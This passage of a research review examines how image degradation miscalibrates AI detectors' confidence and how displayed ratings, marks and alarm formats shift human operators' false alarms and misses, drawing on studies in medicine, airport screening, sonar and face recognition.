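Isotonic regression more than halved the error on clean images, but the mildest corruption undid most of that improvement. None of these corrections increased the error on corrupted images. Chakraborty and colleagues' proposed method, in the last row, sets the temperature according to how an image's confidence ranks among the held-out images. Corruption tends to affect this ranking less than the raw scores. The method's error at the worst severity was still more than four times its error on clean images. An independent test on search images would be more informative than the inventors'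 own results on small photographs.

In medical imaging, the size of the effect depends on the type of image. *CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 pretrained networks with simple classifiers attached, under blur, JPEG compression, reduced contrast, noise and cropping. On photographs of the retina, corruption raised LLaVA-Med's ECE by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. On skin images, it raised MedGemma's ECE by 0.113 and MedSigLIP's by 0.094, although both still separated the classes well. On chest X-rays, no network's ECE rose by more than 0.038.

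Loss of calibration correlated only moderately with loss of discrimination (r = 0.63), so a hospital that checks only whether a classifier still ranks sick patients above healthy ones on blurred images could miss a serious error in its confidence percentages. Recalibration on held-out images cut the ECE by 54 to 77% in six other tests by Lin and colleagues, but it can't restore a distinction that blur has removed from the image.

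The rise can also be small. *COD10K-C* (2026) tested models that look for camouflaged objects, a task close to military search. Corruption raised the ECE of SINet-v2 from 0.024 to 0.039 and that of RobustCODLite from 0.029 to 0.035. These models outline the object pixel by pixel, and the many pixels of obvious background may keep the average error low.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text, so a user can ask it how confident it is. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus for their confidence on images with noise, blur or JPEG compression at five severities. In one case, GPT-4 Vision identified the tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. On a noisier copy of the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again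 with 95% confidence, which in a search task would be a confident miss.

On 36 easy questions, all three models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy at every severity of corruption. Calibration error rose clearly with noise for Claude and Gemini but only slightly with blur or compression. On 29 harder questions, it rose with all three kinds of corruption. The models sometimes refused to answer questions about badly corrupted images, which seems to have helped in some conditions by preventing wrong guesses. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the small number of images makes any single comparison uncertain.

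Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small models on 100 food photographs, each with four possible names for the food. Qwen2-VL's accuracy stayed between 87% and 100% under compression, motion blur, glare, tilting and reduced resolution. Severe low light, which combined darkening with noise, cut accuracy from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The model's stated confidence still averaged 87%, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.650.

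Recalibration on clean images made that failure worse. Qwen2-VL had been slightly underconfident on clean photographs, so the fitted temperature was 0.5, which raises confidence by squaring the odds. This reduced the ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but increased it to 0.756 in severe low light, where a stated confidence of 87% became about 98% even though the model was right only 22% of the time.

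Ferdous also shows why a low ECE is not enough. On clean photographs, the stated confidence was close to the model's accuracy, but it did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities that the model assigned to its own words did, and were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 92% of the time. In severe low light, that figure fell to 62%, and its uncertainty range included chance.

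Training may reduce the problem. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) trained models on altered images, each paired with a confidence label that matched how visible the object was. The models' stated confidence became better calibrated. Neither Ferdous nor Borszukovszki and colleagues tested the largest models of 2026, so their error figures may not apply to those systems.

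### Detectors that lose confidence and miss targets

Poor images often lower an object detector's scores, so real objects fall below the cutoff and the operator sees too few alerts rather than too many.

In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) trained a YOLOv11 detector to find pedestrians in street images. With a cutoff of 0.7, it found an average of 43% of the pedestrians in each image, and 99.6% of its detections were correct. It missed more pedestrians as image quality fell, but the detections it still made on poor images were usually correct. An operator who saw only those detections would have little reason to distrust them.

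Kees and colleagues then lowered the cutoff automatically on poor images. The share of pedestrians found rose to 47%, and the share of detections that were correct fell slightly, to 98.4%. The detector found more pedestrians in 377 images and became less precise in 25.

Limiting misses on poor images can produce many more false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used a YOLOv8x detector with a limit of 20% on the average share of objects it could miss. With a confidence cutoff chosen on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. With cutoffs low enough to meet the limit at night, it produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. In fog, rain, snow and sand, it met the same limit using separate cutoffs, with only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, the detector could therefore appear prone to misses or to false alarms,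 depending on where its developer set the cutoff.

Taylor and colleagues also summarise a 2023 study by Oksuz and colleagues, in which a detector trained on one set of street images missed 58% of the objects in another set, while only 13% of its detections were wrong. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) likewise reports that detections may disappear under strong degradation. Of the signals computed from a detector's output in that study, raw confidence best indicated whether an image was degraded, so confidence does respond to image quality at least sometimes.

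The remaining scores may still be miscalibrated. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested a recalibrated 3D object detector under snow, fog, motion blur and a reduced number of laser beams. Temperature scaling left calibration errors of 10 to 16%, and Platt scaling left 5 to 9%. Poor conditions could explain that difference if they shifted the scores as well as stretching them. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used on unfamiliar data, concludes that they may become overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can vary with the object's type, size and location.

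### What a wrong 75% does to the operator

Suppose a detector gives each of 100 poor images a 75% confidence rating, but only 40 contain a target. Suppose also that the operator responds like the students in Spain's study. At that rating, they reported a target in 63% of the images without one and, as the averages imply, in about 79% of the images with one.

| 100 images marked 75% | 75 contain a target | 40 contain a target |
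|---|---|---|
| Empty images | 25 | 60 |
| False alarms by the operator | 16 | 38 |
| Hits | 59 | 32 |
| Misses | 16 | 8 |
| Share of "yes" reports that are wrong | 21% | 54% |

The operator's false-alarm rate has not changed, but the extra empty images more than double the number of false alarms, and more than half of the operator's reports are now wrong.

If the display had shown an accurate rating of 40%, the false-alarm rate would be about 44% on the straight line through Spain's averages, or 26 false alarms on the same 60 empty images. The inflated rating is therefore responsible for about 12 of the 38 false alarms. It would also produce extra hits, because it makes the operator more willing to say yes to every image.

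The more closely operators follow the rating, the more a wrong rating hurts their performance. An ideal analyst with a d′ of 0.3 who believed the 75% rating would say yes to nearly every image and give almost 60 false alarms. The students' reluctance to use the rating lowered their scores when it was correct, but would limit the harm when it is wrong.

The estimate of 38 false alarms could be too low. The 63% rate is an average over clearer and noisier images. In the smaller study by Spain and Bliss, the rate on the noisier images was 81%, which would mean 49 false alarms. The same target-like speckle may also fool both a real detector and its operator, which could not happen with Spain's simulated ratings. But an operator who learns the true answers might notice that the rating is wrong and discount it.

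An underconfident detector has the reverse effect. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 49 of 100 blurred images marked 25% contain a target. Spain's averages imply that the operator would raise about 18 false alarms instead of 27, but miss about 31 targets instead of 16.

Experiments show that wrong confidence ratings can harm decisions, although these experiments did not use degraded images. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared people who worked with well-calibrated, overconfident and underconfident AI advice. In its first experiment, advice improved accuracy by about 4.7 points less when the system was overconfident than when it was well calibrated, mainly because people misused the advice. When the system was underconfident, advice improved accuracy by about 5.4 points less. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that people very rarely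 reached the right final decision when their own confidence and the AI's were both misplaced. A poor image could easily cause both errors at once.

No experiment appears to have varied image quality and the calibration of the displayed confidence together and measured people's decisions. Spain varied image quality but kept the ratings correct, and the 2026 tests of detectors on corrupted images had no human operators. An experimenter could fill this gap by showing clear and poor images with either correct or inflated ratings. If some participants saw the poor images with an inflated rating of 75% and others saw the same images with the correct rating of 40%, the difference in false alarms would show directly whether the estimate of 12 is right.

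## Results from medical imaging, security screening and face matching

Unlike the students in Spain's study, radiologists, airport screeners and police officers have professional training, and their false alarms have real consequences. Most experiments in these fields test whether a wrong alert makes people report a target that isn't there. Few display a confidence score, and hardly any vary image quality.

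### False positives when the AI is wrong

The medical display most like Spain's is a line of text giving an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested this display with 20 radiology residents, using 15 breast cases that ChatGPT wrote and two radiologists checked. One version of each case had a suitable risk estimate, and the other had an estimate that was 33 to 80 points off. Residents saw only one version of each case.

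When the AI's estimate for a benign case was wrongly high, residents early in their training were much less likely to recommend the right management. Residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging did equally well whether or not the estimate was wrongly high. Each percentage for the benign cases is based on about 25 answers, so the drop among the early residents amounts to seven answers. Nobody judged the cases without AI, so some of the drop may have come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice.

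In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 scans of brain arteries with and without AI marks. Some of the marks were on harmless variations in the vessels. With these false marks, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

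In an earlier experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that experience gave less protection. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Correct answers | Least experienced | Most experienced |
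|---|---|---|
| Benign breast cases, AI estimate right → wrongly high | 76% → 48% | 92% → 92% |
| Brain scans with a false AI mark, without AI → with AI | 63% → 23% | 63% → 63% |
| Mammograms, AI suggestion right → wrong | 80% → 20% | 82% → 46% |

The last row includes errors in both directions, so it is not a measure of false positives alone.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured false positives directly. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, first alone and then with made-up AI results. On eight X-rays without cancer that the supposed AI labelled "Abnormal", the radiologists recommended a follow-up scan 51% of the time alone and 81 to 86% of the time with the label. The label clearly increased false positives, but about 60% of those with AI would probably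 have happened without it. With so few readers and images, the unaided rate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 19% to 82%).

The false-positive rate was highest, at 86%, when radiologists believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. It was 81% when they believed the hospital would delete the result. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with a recorded result felt safer legally. Some false positives may therefore come from a wish to avoid blame rather than a change in what the radiologist sees.

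### Readers who were already wrong

The rate at which people agree with a wrong AI can greatly overstate its influence on them. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the final diagnosis matched its error in 93 (78%). But in 81 of those 93 cases, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong.

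The pathologists had been right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so the 12 in which the AI's error misled them were at least three in ten of those they would otherwise have got right. Across all the diagnoses, however, 477 changed from wrong to right. These counts cover every kind of diagnostic error, not just false positives.

### Sceptical readers and better specificity

An AI can lead radiologists to make more false positives even when they distrust it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists did the second reading of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reading came at random from an AI or from one of five other radiologists, and the second reader saw it as boxes around suspicious spots.

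| False positives among breasts without cancer | After the first reading | After the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 28.5% | 20.5% |
| Radiologist first | 15.5% | 16.4% |

The second readers reduced the number of false positives from the AI by more than a quarter but slightly increased the number from radiologists. When Sossavi and colleagues adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with the AI as first reader. But the AI had started with so many more false positives that the second readers' extra scrutiny didn't make up for them. In a normal screening population, they estimate that AI-first reading would lead to 208 recalls per 1,000 screens, compared with 168 for radiologist-first reading.

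Sossavi and colleagues set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' average sensitivity. A stricter threshold would probably have reduced recalls.

Radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, a large Swedish screening trial, were even more sceptical of AI. They discussed each flagged mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by AI and 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist. Among the recalled women, 22% of those flagged by AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. For every 1,000 flags, there were therefore about 36 false recalls from AI and 137 from a single radiologist. The radiologists may have been too sceptical of the AI, and the investigators planned to check later whether they had dismissed more real cancers.

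The scepticism may arise partly because the AI's mistakes often look harmless to a radiologist. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* examined cancer-free mammograms that had received high AI scores. Most showed only calcifications, small deposits of calcium, which radiologists typically rated as low suspicion. The radiologists knew that these women did not have cancer, which made the deposits easier to dismiss. But Sossavi's second readers did not know the answers, and they still rejected 63% of the AI's boxes around large benign calcifications, compared with only 21% of those around benign masses. A high AI score may therefore cause few human false alarms when it is given to something that people readily recognise as harmless.

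AI can also lower false positives among beginners. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, three inexperienced residents looked for fractures in children's X-rays. With AI, their false-positive rate fell from 9.3% to 7.6%, and they found more fractures. Their diagnosis changed from right to wrong for 1.5% of patients and from wrong to right for 4.1%.

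The fracture study is compatible with the experiments in which false AI findings misled inexperienced readers. Those experiments deliberately included many wrong findings and measured the harm from each, while the fracture study measured the overall effect of an AI that was usually right. A resident who follows most of the AI's advice can be misled when it is wrong and still have fewer false positives in total than without it.

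### Confidence scores and image quality in medicine

The residents in Atman's study saw each percentage with a written interpretation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number from that of the words. It also didn't test whether a wrong estimate of 95% misled residents more than a wrong estimate of 70%. Bernstein's labels and Sossavi's boxes had no confidence scores. In the lung pathology study, AI improved accuracy at every level of the model's confidence, but high-confidence and low-confidence cases may differ in difficulty, so this result doesn't show how accuracy on the same case would change with a different score.

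Studies also use "confidence" for different quantities. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows readers of knee X-rays a score of |2p − 1|, where p is the model's probability for a positive diagnosis. A probability of 75% therefore appears as 50% confidence, and a probability of 87.5% appears as 75%. A reader used to Spain's display would badly misread this score.

An AI can change how sure people are without changing their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents reread mammograms with AI output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but their classification changed in only 9.7%. The study had no second reading without AI, so the changes might have come from simply looking at the images again.

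The medical studies offer even less evidence on image quality. Atman's cases were written descriptions, and Sossavi and colleagues excluded technically inadequate mammograms. Their analysis did include breast density, which matters because dense tissue can hide a tumour. Density had no clear effect on final accuracy in the main comparison, but accuracy combines misses with false positives, and few of the women had very dense breasts.

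*Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested three AI products working alone on chest X-rays and found that the harder an abnormality was to see, the less often they detected it. The products gave 65 to 147 false positives per 1,000 examinations, compared with 2 for human first readers. A radiologist working with one of these products would have to reject nearly all of its false marks to match the human rate, but the study did not test how many of them a radiologist would accept.

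### Airport screeners and an explosives detector

*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested 112 professional airport screeners and analysed the results of 99. The paper's highlights give the number tested as 115. The screeners had 15 seconds to search each X-rayed bag for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated explosives detector put red frames around suspected bombs, marking 48 of the 64 bombs and 32 things that were not bombs.

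The three groups of screeners differed in where the wrong frames appeared. In one group, all 32 were on harmless bags. In another, all 32 were on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the picture. The third group saw 16 of each.

The screeners' false-alarm rate did not differ significantly between the groups and did not exceed the detector's own rate of 7%. However, this overall rate is a weak test of whether wrong frames misled screeners, because at most 32 of the 406 harmless bags each screener saw had a frame. Even if screeners had wrongly accepted half of those frames, their overall rate would have risen by only four percentage points. Screeners followed correct frames far more often than wrong ones, which is better evidence that they checked the detector's alarms against the picture.

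Wrong frames did cause misses. Screeners found about 8 percentage points fewer knives when some or all of these frames appeared on bags that held a gun or knife outside the frame. The frames had no confidence scores, and image quality did not vary. The experiment also had no unaided group, so its results cannot be used to tell whether the detector raised or lowered false alarms overall.

Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag the detector frames to a second search, even if the screener thinks the frame is a false alarm. This would prevent screeners from dismissing a correctly framed bomb, but also from dismissing the detector's false alarms. At a 7% false-alarm rate, the detector alone would send about 70 of every 1,000 harmless bags to a second search.

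*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an earlier experiment with 98 screeners that comes closer to testing image quality. The researchers hid bombs, guns and knives in laptops and other electronic devices. Some screeners saw the devices in a separate tray, and others saw them inside a packed bag, where clutter made the search harder. The detector helped screeners find bombs in the trays, but in the packed bags they ignored many of its alarms and missed many bombs.

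This seems to contradict the idea that people depend more on an aid when they see poorly, but the high proportion of false alarms could explain it. Only 4.2% of the images contained a bomb, so with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, only about 27% of the detector's alarms were correct. A screener who can't judge the picture and considers both errors equally bad should therefore say no, even after an alarm. Saying yes is better only if a miss is at least 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm, which it surely is for a bomb on an aircraft. The screeners may have sensibly treated the alarms as weak evidence but given too little weight to how much worse a miss would be.

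In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found that novices performed worse overall with an aid prone to false alarms than without one. The 45 novices searched bags by uncovering small parts of the picture with a mouse, and a red or green signal showed whether the aid had found a threat. The aid was right 85% of the time but gave false alarms on 8 of every 30 harmless bags. It showed no confidence score, and Rieger and colleagues varied the time limit and the target's location, not image quality.

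### Undersea threat detection without sleep

Fatigue impairs the observer and leaves the image unchanged. If it makes people's impressions of the image noisier, they should rely more on an aid when they are tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 36 military personnel trained to search sonar scans of the seabed for threats. Each person completed four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. One daytime session had no aid. In the other three, the aid marked possible targets with dashed circles, and the person accepted or rejected each one.

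The circles made little difference in the daytime sessions. The hit rate was 79% with and without them, and the false-alarm rate was 82% with circles and 80% without.

Those false-alarm rates are so high because Smith and colleagues counted correct rejections in an unusual way. They divided false alarms by the sum of false alarms and correct rejections, as usual, but counted a correct rejection only when someone correctly identified another kind of target object or, in the aided sessions, rejected a wrong circle. Correctly passing over empty seabed did not count. Someone who made 20 false reports and correctly identified five other objects would therefore have a false-alarm rate of 80%, however much seabed they had searched. Because rejecting circles could also lower the rate in the aided sessions, aided and unaided sessions with similar rates may have had different numbers of false alarms.

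People accepted 27% of the wrong circles in the daytime, 21% after midnight and 23% the next morning, so they showed no sign of depending more on the aid when tired. Their false-alarm rate also fell, to 73% in the last two sessions. But they had had more practice by then, which could have hidden an effect of fatigue.

But their own confidence became less informative. On a five-point scale, average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 in the daytime to 2.5 the next morning, while confidence in hits stayed about the same. In real missions, people use these ratings to help decide what equipment to send to investigate or destroy an object, so higher confidence in false alarms could waste resources. The circles did not show the system's confidence, and Smith and colleagues did not vary the quality of the sonar images.

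### False matches in face recognition

In face matching, a false alarm is a decision that two photos show the same person when they don't. An algorithm makes a false match when it scores photos of two different people as similar enough to match, or puts the wrong person on a list of candidates. The human error comes later, when a reviewer fails to reject that match.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked volunteers to judge whether pairs of faces showed the same person. Some pairs came with a label giving an earlier decision. The labels shifted the volunteers' threshold for calling a pair a match but did not change how well they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. A "same person" label therefore made false matches more likely, much as a high rating did in Spain's experiment. It made no difference whether the volunteers believed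 the decision came from a computer or a human. The labels gave a verdict without a confidence score, so the experiment does not show whether a higher score would have had a larger effect.

Poor photos tend to make face-matching algorithms miss matches, just as poor images tend to make object detectors miss objects. This is because a blurred face often scores below the system's minimum similarity for a match, even when compared with another photo of the same person. Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have found that missed matches depend heavily on image quality, while false matches can occur with good photos and are more common for some demographic groups.

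A police face search may have no minimum similarity score, so the software can return the most similar faces in its database however weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, every face on the list is wrong and the reviewer must reject them all.

Reviewers can also respond to a poor image by replacing it. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (Garvie, 2019) describes a New York case in which a pixelated image of a suspected beer thief produced no useful matches. Detectives thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a clear photo of Harrelson instead. They picked a candidate from the results, and police arrested him.

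### Arrests that began with a false match

Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Investigators had run a face search on a poor still from the shop's security video, and the software returned an old driving-licence photo of Williams. Police put that photo in a line-up, and a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft picked it out.

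The software made the false match, but people failed to reject it at several points. The line-up looked like independent evidence, although the contractor was comparing Williams with the same poor video. A face search also selects people who resemble the culprit, so the same resemblance may mislead both the software and a witness, just as speckle can mislead both a detector and its operator. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that police would no longer arrest people based solely on a face-recognition result or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

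Better images do not remove the risk of a false match, and Williams's arrest alone cannot show how much the poor image contributed. Finding out would require running the same search with a clear picture of the thief to see whether Williams still appeared in the results and whether the investigators still accepted him as the match.

### The Baltimore County school alert

In October 2025, software that searches school camera footage for guns raised an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been holding a bag of crisps. Police handcuffed and searched him but found no weapon.

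According to the principal's letter to families, human reviewers in the school system's safety department cancelled the detector's false alarm after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal still reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. School officials later said the principal had not realised that the alert had been cancelled.

The public accounts establish that a person correctly rejected the alert, but police still responded because the people who acted on it did not know about the rejection. The accounts do not establish that a displayed confidence score influenced anyone, or that poor image quality caused the software's mistake.

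## Ways to show confidence, and what they do to false alarms

A designer who wants operators to give fewer false alarms can change the alarm's scale or wording, the marks on the image, the moment when advice appears, or what operators know about the detector. Any of these can make people more reluctant to say yes, which also raises misses, or help them tell targets from non-targets, which can lower both errors. In this example, calculated from normal curves, an observer halves a false-alarm rate of 31% in each way:

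| | d′ | c | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| More reluctant to say yes | 1 | 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Better at telling targets apart | 2 | 0 | 16% | 16% |

A confidence rating works by moving people's thresholds, but it can still produce the improvement in the last row. That improvement appears only when d′ is calculated over all the ratings together. Spain's averages imply that this pooled d′ is about 0.5, compared with 0.3 in the control group. A fair test of a display should use the pooled d′ and report false alarms and misses separately.

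### Graded alarms

Unlike an ordinary alarm, which is either on or off, a likelihood alarm has several levels, so the operator can see whether the evidence barely passed the cutoff or passed it easily. The detector computes its score the same way for both alarms, and only the way that score is turned into a message changes.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms in 1988 with people who did a tracking task and a monitoring task at once. According to Spain, people with a likelihood alarm performed better and divided their attention more appropriately than those with an on-off alarm. Some of that benefit may depend on having two tasks, since a graded alarm helps a busy person decide when to look up. Spain's summary doesn't separate false alarms from misses.

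In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Spain also describes, pilots flew 28 simulated flights in icy conditions with a system that diagnosed ice build-up. Some pilots knew only that the system was 70% accurate. Others saw its confidence change between 89%, 50% and 25%, and they made better decisions and stalled less often. The first group followed the system too much, while the second followed it roughly in proportion to its confidence. That resembles probability matching, so the second group could probably have done even better. The task was not image search, and the nearest equivalent of a false alarm was following a wrong diagnosis.

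Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared three alarm formats on baggage images. Graduate students had nine seconds to search each X-ray for knives, guns, scissors or cutters, and 30% of the bags contained one. A simulated detector put a red rectangle around suspected items and displayed a message. The binary alarm read "Danger" or "Safe". The likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. The third format hid every "Safe" bag, so the students checked only the "Danger" ones.

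Each student worked with a detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable and judged 100 bags with each format. Zhou's settings give these shares of bags with a forbidden item:

| Message | 70% reliable | 80% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: "Danger" | 50% | 63% | 79% |
| Binary: "Safe" | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| Likelihood: "Danger" | 69% | 77% | 89% |
| Likelihood: "Warning" | 41% | 44% | 43% |
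| Likelihood: "Possible safe" | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Likelihood: "Safe" | 9% | 5% | 2% |

The table shows that "Danger" was a much stronger sign of a forbidden item in the likelihood alarm than in the other alarm, although Zhou states that "Danger" and "Safe" conveyed the same information in both. "Warning" counted as advice that an item was present, but most bags with that message were harmless. At 70% reliability, a student who said yes to every "Warning" would catch 12 items and give 17 false alarms per 100 bags.

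With the binary alarm, the students' d′ rose from about 1.8 at 70% reliability to 2.4 at 80% and 2.8 at 90%. With the likelihood alarm, it rose between 70% and 80% but fell to 1.87 at 90%, below the detector's own 2.56. The difference between the alarms was significant only at 90%. Zhou recommends likelihood alarms for less reliable detectors, but the performance results don't establish an advantage there. Students' comments and trust ratings favoured the likelihood alarm at 70%, though the differences in ratings were not significant.

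Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion when the detector was nearly always right, but this is very unlikely to be the whole explanation. For a neutral observer, a fall in d′ from 2.8 to 1.87 means about nine more errors per 100 bags, yet only 16 bags in 100 had an uncertain message. Either the students also made errors on bags with clear messages, or a few students did very badly.

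The second possibility is a real concern, because the study has only 18 valid datasets, six at each reliability level. Zhou recruited 21 people and explains only one exclusion, a man whose accuracy was below the detector's. Excluding people for that reason could hide the harm the experiment was meant to detect. The online abstract of *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* also gives different test statistics from the full paper and reports a significant overall effect of alarm type, which the full paper does not find.

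The study does not report the students' false-alarm or miss rates, and it had no unaided condition. Zhou estimates their unaided d′ at roughly 2. If that is right, the binary alarm from the 70% reliable detector made them slightly worse than they would have been without it.

The third format hides the "Safe" bags. Students can give false alarms only on bags they see, so they can't give more than the detector's own 21, 14 and 7 per 100 bags at the three reliability levels. Hiding the "Safe" bags also guarantees at least 9, 6 and 3 misses per 100. Students in the 70% group found this unacceptable, while those in the 90% group gave this format their highest trust ratings.

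### Wording a low rating as confidence that no target is present

Spain proposes replacing "25% confident that a target could be present" with "75% confident that a target is not present". The information would be the same, but the operator would read it differently. Spain bases this on research by Yates and colleagues (1998) on choices between two options, which suggests showing only confidence levels from 50% to 100% because people misread lower ones. Many of Spain's students misread the 25% rating as meaning that the detector was poor.

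If the new wording made the low rating as persuasive as the high one, it would move the students' threshold about twice as far towards "no". With a d′ of 0.3, their false-alarm rate on those images would fall from about 34% to 25%, and their miss rate would rise from 54% to 64%. Because three quarters of the images have no target, the students would make about seven fewer false alarms and two or three more misses per 100 images. The change would be worthwhile unless a miss were more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

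With the negative wording, an operator who sees "75%" but overlooks "not" will draw the opposite conclusion from the one intended, and a red bar filled to three quarters would make that mistake more likely. "Probably empty: 75%", with a bar that extends in the other direction, would avoid both problems. The display would still need a neutral message around 50%, because otherwise a tiny change in the score would switch it from "51% target" to "51% no target".

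Spain suggested this wording after the experiment and did not test it. Zhou also used positive phrases for the absence of a target, "Possible safe" and "Safe", in a likelihood alarm, but did not compare them with a low "Danger" rating. Researchers could test the wording directly by showing two groups the same images and ratings, with a different wording for each group, and comparing their false alarms and misses.

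### Shading instead of boxes

A mark on the image changes where people search, which Spain's message could not do. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) compared two kinds of mark on satellite photographs. People recruited online searched the photographs for restaurants of one fast-food chain. Hard highlighting drew a red box wherever a neural network was at least 50% confident, about six boxes per image. Soft highlighting tinted the image red, more strongly where the network was more confident.

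In the last of Kneusel and Mozer's seven experiments, 90 people each judged 36 images, two thirds of which contained a restaurant. They could choose one location or answer that there was no restaurant. They found 18% of the restaurants without marks, 29% with boxes and 34% with shading. Both kinds of mark also led to more false alarms on images without a restaurant, with no significant difference between them.

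Kneusel and Mozer also report a higher d′ with shading (2.70) than with boxes (2.49) or no marks (1.90), although the advantage over boxes was only marginally significant when they calculated d′ for each person. These values conflict with the reported rise in false alarms. Under the paper's formula, they imply a fall, from about 22% of empty images without marks to 11% with boxes and 9% with shading. The comparison of false alarms is more direct than the d′ values, which depend on treating each image as 100 separate patches, so the rise seems the safer result and the size of the gain in d′ is doubtful.

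Results were more favorable to shading in earlier experiments in the series, but those experiments were weaker tests of false alarms. When a buzzer sounded after each wrong click and people could try again, they found 71% of the restaurants with shading, 63% with boxes and 44% without marks. Shading helped even with restaurants that the network had rated below 50%, which a box would not have marked. However, people also searched the empty images for longer with shading (11.3 seconds) than with boxes (9.6 seconds). In other experiments, which used arrays of handwritten digits, clicking on the wrong digit had no effect.

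Kneusel and Mozer cite a similar experiment in which people searched clusters of coloured dots. Rings whose shade varied with the detector's confidence worked better than rings that were either present or absent. Neither kind of image varied in noise or blur. On a poor image, a miscalibrated detector would tint empty ground strongly, and the person would see little detail that could help them reject the false alarm.

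### Automatic, on-request and confirm-afterwards marks

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, kept the marks the same but changed when they appeared. In each condition, students with some training looked for cancer in 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained one. Red boxes correctly marked 60 of the cancers, while 20 had a box in the wrong place and 20 had no box. A quarter of the cancer-free images also had a box.

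In the automatic condition, the boxes appeared with the image. In the on-request condition, people first answered without help and could then ask to see any box. In the confirm condition, they also answered first, but the program then always showed the image again with any box and asked for a final answer.

| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: automatic | 26% | 30% |
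| First experiment: on request | 32% | 17% |
| Second experiment: automatic | 29% | No significant difference |
| Second experiment: confirm afterwards | 21% | No significant difference |

On-request marks lowered false alarms but raised misses. Taken at face value, the rates imply 117 fewer false alarms and six more misses per 1,000 images, so automatic marks would be preferable only if a miss were at least about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A missed cancer could easily be that bad. Cancer is rarer in real screening, so the same changes in error rates would mean many more false alarms avoided for each extra miss.

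People asked for the marks on only 34% of the images, so they never saw most of the wrong ones. This probably explains much of the drop in false alarms. When they did ask and the mark was wrong, they gave more false alarms than in the automatic condition. They may have asked mainly when they were unsure, so this doesn't prove that asking for a mark makes it more persuasive.

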